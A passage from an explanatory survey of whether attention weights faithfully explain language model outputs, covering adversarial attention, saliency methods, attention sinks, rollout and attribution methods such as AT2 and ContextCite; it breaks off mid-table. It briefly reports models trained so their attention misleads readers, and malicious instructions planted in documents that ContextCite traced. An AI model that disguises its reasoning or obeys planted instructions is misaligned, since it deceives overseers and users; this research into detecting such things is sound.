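Wiegreffe and Pinter began by giving every hidden state the same weight and retraining the network. If accuracy barely falls, the task doesn't need attention, and an attention map cannot explain much. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and on newsgroup posts from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. F1 fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706, and on IMDB, from 0.902 to 0.879.

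They trained eight more networks from different random starting values to see how much attention varies by chance. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there seem less surprising. This variation isn't by itself evidence for or against faithfulness, because two networks can reach the same label in different ways and each map could be accurate for its own network.

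Then they trained an adversary, a complete network that learns to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

change in prediction − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work through one set of learned parameters for all texts. It still succeeded to a large extent. On IMDB, one adversary's weights were 0.615 away from the original's on average, close to the 0.69 maximum, and its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's. On diabetes, a similar distance of 0.646 cost more, with F1 falling to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but consider that Jain and Wallace had greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

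The remaining test was a diagnostic with frozen weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere. Their idea was that if attention picks out words that really bear on the label, its weights should help even this network. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
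|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself on all four datasets. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, but not on anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original. So ordinary attention contains information about which words go with which label.

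This does not show that the map is faithful. The diagnostic measures whether the highlighted words are informative for another network, and the BiLSTM could have reached its prediction in a different way. The IMDB adversary, for example, classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights were poor guides to which words were informative. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) raises a more practical worry by showing that developers can train models whose attention misleads readers about which words the models rely on.

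By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both teams had found alternative weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They also showed that people could read one of the adversary plots either way. The prediction error rises quickly as the weights move apart, which suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate. But the errors are small in absolute terms, and the random variation between networks is high.

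### Why choose attention?

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova observed that most papers in the debate were meant to help a developer who needs a faithful answer find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. Researchers had already built saliency methods for this purpose, so Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should prefer attention.

Saliency methods assign each input word a score for its effect on the output. A simple one multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's vector, because the gradient alone measures only sensitivity. For example, if the output is three times an input value and that value is 0, the output is sensitive to the input, but the input contributes nothing. Other methods pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, or blank out words and measure how the output changes.

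These methods generally cover the whole path from the input words to the prediction, while attention weights describe one point along the way, after the network may already have mixed information from different words. Attention also has little advantage in convenience, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also point out that if researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, they might as well use the gradients.

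They acknowledged that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that a list of separate word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. They also did not object to studying attention to learn what it does inside a network, or to using it for other purposes. In one experiment they cited, attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) offer two answers to Bastings and Filippova. First, models learn attention anyway in order to perform well, so it would be useful if it also explained their output. Second, the debate has prompted work on making attention more faithful. These are reasons to keep researching attention, but they don't give a developer a reason to trust an ordinary attention map over a saliency method today.

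### When explanations disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments as convincing. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, questioned even this common ground. They compared attention with five newer methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, which has several attention layers, they used attention rollout, a way of combining the layers' weights into one score per word. On IMDB reviews, the average values of Kendall's τ were:

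| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |

With the BiLSTM, the other methods mostly agree with each other, but attention differs from them. The methods show no such consensus with the transformer. There, attention agrees with DeepLIFT more than LIME or Integrated Gradients does, and even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same importance score, barely agree.

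Two methods can also agree because they work in similar ways. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, which mostly explains their 0.94 agreement, and both could be wrong. Low agreement can be uninformative too. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average τ was only 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently. There may also be several good rankings. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, nobody can say which should rank first.

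Neely and colleagues advise against validating attention by its agreement with other methods. Without an independent standard of correctness, the correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. Jain and Wallace's correlations are therefore not evidence that attention is unfaithful, and later papers cannot show that they made attention more faithful by raising those correlations. Neely and colleagues' suggested alternative, having people check whether explanations match their intuition, is less persuasive because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

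### Facts and definitions

Bibal and colleagues' survey makes it easier to separate the factual disagreements from those about the word "explanation". One factual question is how much a model's output depends on its attention weights, and the answer varies greatly with the task. According to the survey, Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that altering the learned weights seriously harms performance in translation and in tasks with two texts, but not when a recurrent network classifies a single text. Most of the debate had concentrated on single-text classification, where attention matters least.

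Other results partly support this. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights was much more disruptive for questions about CNN articles. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and sentence pairs, but could not get them to produce different weights. This may mean that those tasks constrain attention more tightly, or just that the training method didn't suit them. Vashishth and colleagues also reported that attention agrees with measures of importance on such tasks, but this conflicts with Jain and Wallace's results, where the correlations for the CNN questions were among the lowest.

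The argument over uniqueness is mainly about what counts as an explanation. If an explanation is a plausible justification of a prediction, there can be more than one, and people have to judge whether each is any good. When Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the most heavily weighted words were relevant, their answers largely agreed. If an explanation must instead show which inputs were responsible for the prediction, even Wiegreffe and Pinter regard Jain and Wallace's uniqueness requirement as well defined. Under that definition, a model that can produce the same prediction with very different weights is a real problem for attention maps.

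Bibal and colleagues report a stronger, philosophical argument that attention weights alone can never be causal explanations, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network. This argument, too, depends on how one defines a causal explanation. It leaves open the practical question of what happens to the output when someone changes the weights or the input.

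The theory has not settled the matter either. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### From small classifiers to chat models

A BiLSTM with one attention layer is very different from a model that answers questions about a contract. The classifiers in the dispute typically produced one row of attention weights per text, while Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 40 layers of 40 heads each, produces about 160,000 rows for a 100-token text. Bibal and colleagues found few studies in the debate that dealt with multiple heads.

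Some of the old results probably don't transfer. A BiLSTM can move information between words without attention, which helps explain why equal weights did so little damage. A standard transformer can move it only through attention, so its attention as a whole is indispensable. Jain and Wallace's search also had to preserve only one probability. A chat model has a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which makes the search harder, but it also has many more weights to adjust, which makes it easier. We can't tell from the 2019 experiments which effect is larger.

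Serrano and Smith's test would need changing too. It removes hidden states until the label changes, which works when there are five or ten labels. They warned that a language model has so many more possible outputs that almost anything might change its choice. The change could be as trivial as "It opened in 1962" becoming "The bridge opened in 1962".

The concern about mixed hidden states does apply to transformers, and their many layers of attention make it more serious. In a deep network, a heavy weight at the position of "1962" falls on a hidden state that may contain information from the whole preceding text. The tests on Llama in the previous section, where raw attention was only middling for sufficiency on average, are more direct evidence than anything from 2019. In 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe themselves thought attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs but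 was still important for understanding how transformers work.

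## Why can a heavily attended word have little effect?

Suppose an attention head gives a full stop a weight of 0.8 and "1962" a weight of 0.2. An attention map would shade the full stop four times as heavily. But the head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and these vectors differ in length. If the full stop's vector has a length of 0.1 and the vector for "1962" has a length of 2.0, their weighted lengths are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, so the year contributes five times as much as the full stop.

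A heavily attended word can have little effect for several other reasons, and researchers have proposed corrections for most of them.

### The length of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring these products instead of the weights alone. They write a head's output as

α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

where α is the attention weight, x is a token's hidden state and f(x) is the vector that the head's value and output matrices make from it. A token's contribution is then the length of αf(x). They call this norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for length.

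They tested it on BERT-base, which has 144 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the vector f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

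The correction matters most for the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph in BERT's input. This token gets very large attention weights but contributes little, because its vector tends to be shorter when its weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so a large weight is usually a fair but noisy sign of a large contribution to that head's output.

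Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest contribution gave an error rate of 25.0, against 29.8 for the word with the largest weight. Two programs built for word matching had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Using contributions improved the matches, but people supplied the correct answers, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The length of a contribution also doesn't show what later layers do with it.

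### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to gather must still put its weight somewhere. Earlier researchers had suspected that BERT's heads put it on the separator token, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found support this. In decoder models, the weight usually goes to the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

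Dangal and Shakya (2026) found an example by accident in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, when they measured how attention weights fall with distance in several small models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 places back was 13 per cent of the weight on a token 5 places back, but at exactly 100 places back it was 3.7 times the 5-place weight. The 100-place measurement had landed on the first token of the text because of how they sampled positions, and they left that distance out of their analysis.

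The simplest correction is to leave the sink out of the map and rescale the remaining weights, but this can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to "1962" and 0.04 to everything else. Without the first token, "1962" gets 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, and the head seems to concentrate on the date although it is gathering very little. Norm-based analysis avoids this because it keeps the sink in the calculation and shows that the sink's contribution is small. In gpt-oss, where a head doesn't have to put its weight on any token, the total weight on the text can show how much the head is gathering.

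### Mixed hidden states

Hidden states mix information from different tokens, so a heavy weight on a full stop could be how the date reaches the answer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the original words.

The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. Because each block adds its output to the existing hidden state, rollout gives half the total to the token's own previous state:

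A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

It then multiplies these matrices across the layers, which means multiplying the proportions along each path from an input word to the final position and adding up the results. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this with a small worked example.

Take a two-layer model and just three tokens, "1962", a full stop and the last token of the question. In layer 1, the full stop gives 0.9 of its weight to "1962" and 0.1 to itself, and the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.8 to the full stop, 0.1 to "1962" and 0.1 to itself. After the adjustment, the layer 2 proportions are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55, and the full stop in layer 1 takes 0.45 from "1962". The date reaches the last token along two paths:

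via the full stop: 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18

directly: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The total for "1962" is 0.23, and the full stop keeps 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. The map of layer 2 alone would show 0.1 for "1962" and 0.8 for the full stop.

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each word to the final position. It is much slower than rollout, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens rather than the square.

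Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each attention score:

| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
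| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout is clearly better than raw attention in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, does almost as well as rollout at its best. Every method did badly on a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews by sentiment. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, and did not test them against any benchmark independent of the model.

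Rollout still uses only the attention weights. It leaves out the length of the value vectors and the MLP blocks, and it counts the weight on a sink as information. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for an encoder, where every token can attend to the whole text. They warn that without a prior correction, it will favour early tokens in a decoder, because every later position can attend to them.

### Support and suppression

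Attention weights are never negative, but a contribution can make an answer less likely. A head's direct effect on the logit for "1962" through one token is

effect = α × (f(x) · u)

where u is the column for "1962" in the model's output matrix. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the opening date and 0.5 to the year construction began, and the dot products are 2 and −2. The first raises the logit by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. An attention map would shade them equally. If the vectors are equally long, norm-based analysis can't tell them apart either.

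Something similar happens in a large chat model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and "No" when they changed the colour to red. When the colour fits, one set of heads attends from the colour back to "banana" and pushes the model towards "Yes". When the colour is wrong, a different set attends to the same word and pushes the model towards "No". So strong attention to "banana" can favour either answer, depending on the head.

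One correction is to use gradients, which can be positive or negative. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with relevance scores passed back through the network, removes negative contributions, and produces a separate map for each possible label. Each map better shows the support for its label, but it leaves out the words that counted against that label, which a reader would also need to understand why a model rejected 1957.

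### Why a head attends to a word

Even a perfectly corrected map would show only where a head gathered information, not why. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method for tracing the model's computation correctly showed that the second "Sally" came from the first, but it didn't explain why the relevant heads attended to "Sally" instead of some other word.

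Kamath and colleagues' method, QK attribution, breaks up the score that a head computes before softmax. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a small number of features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Since the score comes from multiplying a query by a key, and each is now a sum, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

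score = sum of (query feature × key feature × how well they match) + remaining terms

If the current token has two active features and the earlier token has three, there are six terms, one for each pair of features. The remaining terms cover constant biases and whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The largest terms show which combinations of features produced the high score.

Using this method, Kamath and colleagues found two stages in the Aunt Sally example. First, heads at "Sally" match a first name with the title before it and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where certain heads used it to compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for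 aunts instead. The change had to be made in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads to have this effect, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

In another test, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carried "B" to the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on that option. They responded to it somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the feature on B and adding it to A or C changed the model's answer to that option. In the banana example, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to the relevant heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

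These experiments are much better evidence than an attention map, because they change the proposed cause and check the result. But they cover only a handful of short prompts, and the labels describe what the heads do on those prompts only. The method explains a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the features that kept a head from attending to a word, but they have to find the important ones by hand. Many models build each token's position into the queries and keys, which the basic method doesn't cover. In the multiple-choice example, they could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because tracing it led to parts of the hidden states that the features did not capture.

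### Three tests from 2026

If attention weights predicted effects well, raising a weight would change the output, and removing the most heavily weighted sources would hurt the model's performance most. Three studies from 2026 tested these expectations, each in an unusual setting.

Dangal and Shakya tested the idea that function words (articles, prepositions and, in their definition, punctuation) help a model retain earlier text. They added a constant to the attention score of every function word before softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant raised the average attention weight on these words by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but they ran it with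 only two random seeds.

This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. All the models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for words 5 tokens back, so attention may not have risen at 40 to 90 tokens, where they report many of the null results. They also applied the same change to every head. If fewer than a tenth of heads do most of the retrieving, as Bayram's counts suggest, a change that suits those heads could be useless or harmful in the rest.

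Dangal and Shakya also use a memory test to argue against the idea that fading attention causes forgetting. Each model had to pick the right name out of four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5 per cent. They cite this gap as evidence, but attention fades faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower score fits the idea they are arguing against. The trend within each model supports their view better. OPT-1.3B's score rose from 36.0 to 84.0 per cent between 10 and 80 tokens, even though its average attention weight fell by about 70 per cent over the same range. But the competing names were also further apart at longer distances, which makes this comparison less conclusive.

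Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, studied a tiny two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. From 128 numbers computed from the curve, the model predicts the curve's rank (0 or 1), which reflects how plentiful its rational solutions are. It is right about 99 per cent of the time. To measure the effect of each position, Konda copied its internal state from a run on one curve into a run on another, and recorded how far the output moved towards that of the first. The table compares some of these effects with the attention weights in one head of the first layer:

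| Position | Effect of copying | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect and almost no attention, while position 11 has the most attention and almost no effect. The effects are all small, so their exact order may not mean much, and another head could be gathering the number at position 31. The attention map did show what kind of input mattered, though not which inputs mattered most. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest.

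The third study looks at attention over layers instead of words. A newer design called Block Attention Residuals replaces the running sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier states, and the model learns to set the weights with softmax. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) asked a model of this type, with 0.6 billion parameters, to look up values in short lists. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer:

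| Source | Weight in attention blocks | Effect of removal | Weight in MLP blocks | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block of layers | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP blocks, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. The most recent finished block has a weight of nearly 0.1 in both places, but removing it makes almost no difference. These results come from one small model that answered only 54 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Also, a source that seems useless might contain information the model can get elsewhere.

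Javadov's control was an ordinary model loaded into software for the new design, and the software displayed weights for it. The weights came from a fixed formula and were the same for every input, with an average of 0.840 on the current block. Someone who saw only the display could have thought the model had learned them.

### Learning how much each head counts

These results show that averages and single heads can mislead, not that attention weights are uninformative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) make the best case for attention in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They treat each head's weights as a separate measurement and learn how to combine them to predict the effect of removing part of the text.

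Their method is called AT2, for Attribution with Attention. For each source, such as a sentence of the document, it adds up a head's weights on the words of that sentence and averages the totals over the words of the answer. The score for the source is then

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₕaₕ

where a₁ to aₕ are the results for the individual heads and θ₁ to θₕ are learned coefficients. For Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients, one per head. An ordinary averaged map is the special case where all of them are equal.

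In an example with two heads, the first gives 0.7 of its attention to a sentence about the bridge's opening and 0.1 to a sentence about its paintwork. The second gives 0.1 to the opening and 0.8 to the paintwork. Averaged across the heads, the paintwork ranks higher, with 0.45 against 0.40. But if each head's attention is multiplied by a coefficient, 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, and the results are added, the opening scores 0.71 and the paintwork 0.18.

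Heads in real models differ this much. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the report, and two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. *RCStat* (2025) has a similar example from a sales report, where the best head in a layer picked out the correct figure and the average over all heads also included irrelevant words.

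To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 examples, giving each source a one-half chance of being left out. They recorded the probability of the original answer for each version, then adjusted the coefficients so that the scores of the remaining sources correlated with that probability as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

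"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on news summaries and three sets of questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It also tested whether AT2 could identify which parts of a reasoning model's written thoughts had led to its answer. One measure was how far the answer's log-probability fell after the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities when random sets of sources were removed. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients on both measures. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new model of removal effects for every answer, which needs at least 32 runs per answer to reach similar accuracy. At that rate, AT2 takes less total computation, including its training, after about 2,000 answers.

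AT2 did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. It did about as well when trained on examples from a general dataset as on examples from the task itself. On questions that require combining two passages, the model gave better answers when it was asked again with only the passages that had the highest AT2 scores.

This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about which evidence a model uses. But that information becomes reliable only after thousands of interventions have shown which heads matter, so an ordinary attention map is still unreliable. The coefficients can account for heads that gather little information or usually suppress an answer, but not for a value vector that is short in only one text.

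Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that AT2 adds up separate scores, so it misses cases where two sentences matter only in combination. Another limit they acknowledge is that an attention head gathers information for all possible next words at once. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention will probably cover evidence for both, whichever word it writes.

The ambiguity of removal also affects AT2. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four other methods, most of which rely on removing parts of the text. They compared the rankings before and after training models on material that overlapped with the documents. In Llama 3 8B, the two sets of rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful, because they think a supporting passage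 should keep its score even if the model already knows the fact. But a changed score is correct if the question is what the output depends on, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which adapts AT2 to models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The method learns to predict the effect of removing each passage. It also uses attention weights from the positions just before the last one, and this addition accounts for most of its advantage over AT2. It adds 2 to 7 per cent to the time a decision takes. On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, it found human-marked evidence more often than AT2 did. On 20 of 24 models, it also did better than removing each passage in turn, the method it had learned from.

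Cheng and colleagues say they want to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not the model used them. Their method often finds the right passage even when the model gives the wrong answer. If a model says that the Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1957, the method may well highlight the sentence with the correct date, 1962. That would help a person correct the mistake, but it would not show where 1957 came from.

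## How do interventions show which evidence a model used?

Suppose a model's answer is that the Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1957. The most direct way to find out where the date came from is to change the document and ask again. For example, someone could change the year construction began to 1953 and see whether the answer becomes 1953. Researchers can also leave the text alone and intervene inside the network by blocking attention between chosen words, switching off attention heads, or copying hidden states from one run into another. All of these methods give causal evidence, but each tests something different.

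### Deleting or editing a sentence

The Golden Gate Bridge is the hardest case, because the document agrees with what the model learned in training. If the answer stays "1937" after someone deletes the sentence with the date, the model may or may not have used that sentence. Changing the year to 1939 sets the document against memory. Together, the two tests have four main outcomes:

| After deleting the sentence | After changing it to 1939 | What this establishes |
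|---|---|---|
| "1937" | "1937" | Memory is enough, and it overrides the document |
| "1937" | "1939" | Memory is enough, but the document overrides it |
| No date | "1939" | The answer depends on the date in the document |
| No date | "1937" | The sentence matters, but the year in it does not |

The last outcome sounds odd but could happen if a sentence about the opening helps the model recall a date it learned in training.

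Editing the date also makes the document conflict with what the model learned in training. If the model then answers "1939", the document determines the answer when the two sources disagree. In the original run they agreed, so both may have contributed to the answer "1937". The result also depends on how plausible the edit is, since a model might give the edited date if it is 1939 but not if it is 1839. And the tester has to change every clue to the date, because a leftover mention of the fiftieth anniversary in 1987 would still support 1937.

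### Many random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned deletion into a general method for generated answers. It looks for the sentences that led the model to a statement, such as the construction date in the 1957 example, whether or not those sentences support the statement.

For each answer, ContextCite makes random versions of the document, keeping each sentence with probability one-half. It records the probability p of the original answer under each version, converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence. The conversion helps because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities.

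Take the Tolven Strait document from the earlier examples and ignore the sentences about paintwork:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "1962" | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date and anniversary | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Opening date only | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Anniversary only | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Neither | 0.04 | −3.18 |

The best linear fit gives the opening date a score of about 4.0 and the anniversary 1.4. Deleting only the anniversary lowers the converted value by 0.46, because the opening date is still there. When the opening date is already missing, deleting the anniversary lowers the value by 2.33. The anniversary's score is the average of these two drops, so random deletions can reveal redundant evidence that single deletions almost miss. However, one score can't show that the two sentences are redundant with each other.

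Answers usually depend on only a few sentences, so ContextCite uses a fitting method (LASSO) that sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three benchmarks, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs consistently matched or outperformed averaged attention, gradients, similarity in meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. Averaged attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi. The tests measured the effects of deletion, which ContextCite fits directly, so it had an advantage over attention. AT2, the method from the previous section, later learned to predict the same effects from attention weights.

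Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in documents. When these changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

If the model answers from memory, ContextCite should attribute the answer to no sentence in the document. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, no deletion changes the answer, so the scores would be near zero. But they would also be near zero for a model that would switch to "1939" if the document gave that date. A developer who wants to know whether the model follows its memory or the document when they conflict still has to edit the date.

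### Influence through the model's own words

When ContextCite explains one statement in a long answer, it keeps everything the model wrote before that statement, which can hide important evidence. Suppose the document says that the ferry closed in 1961 and that the bridge opened a year later. The model writes "The ferry closed in 1961", and then "So the bridge opened in 1962". Deleting the ferry sentence from the document may not reveal that the second statement depended on it, because the model can still get 1961 from its own first sentence.

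*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method called CAGE that traces this indirect influence. It scores how strongly each sentence the model writes depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the answer. The scores can come from deletion, gradients or another method. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. With made-up numbers for the ferry example:

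| Sentence the model writes | Ferry closed in 1961 (document) | Bridge opened a year later (document) | Ferry closed in 1961 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry closed in 1961 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| So the bridge opened in 1962 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The total influence on the final sentence is then

ferry sentence in the document: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

bridge sentence in the document: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

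The bridge sentence would seem three times as important as the ferry sentence if we counted only direct influence. For longer answers, CAGE adds up every such path with the matrix formula A(I − A)⁻¹, where A holds the direct influences and I is the identity matrix.

The researchers compared five scoring methods with and without CAGE, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It counted how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Adding CAGE improved the score in 17 of 20 comparisons. The score rose from 0.191 to 0.442 with sentence deletion on Qwen 3 4B, but fell from 0.160 to 0.151 with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B. This test assumes that the model used the sentences a person would need, so it partly measures plausibility.

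CAGE also won all 40 deletion tests on the arithmetic problems, with an average improvement of 16 per cent. These tests are better evidence of faithfulness. However, some improvements on other datasets were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184.

When a model answers from memory, CAGE's rescaling can make even very weak influences look large, because it always divides a total of 1 among the prompt's sentences. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, CAGE could give the document most of the credit even if deleting the document barely changes the answer. CAGE also discards evidence that counted against an answer. The researchers defend both choices as ways to keep the calculation stable.

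*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies the long written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence of the question or one step of the reasoning at a time and runs the model over the remaining text. It measures how each removal changes the average log-probability of the words in every later step. A linear model then turns these changes into a score for each pair of a removed part and a later step. With 10 question sentences and 50 reasoning steps, there are 1,725 pairs, but scoring them takes only 60 runs besides the original.

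Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by removing the highest-ranked earlier steps, up to 20 per cent of them, and measuring the fall in log-probability. These are the areas under the resulting curves on school maths problems, where higher is better ("DS" marks models trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model):

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
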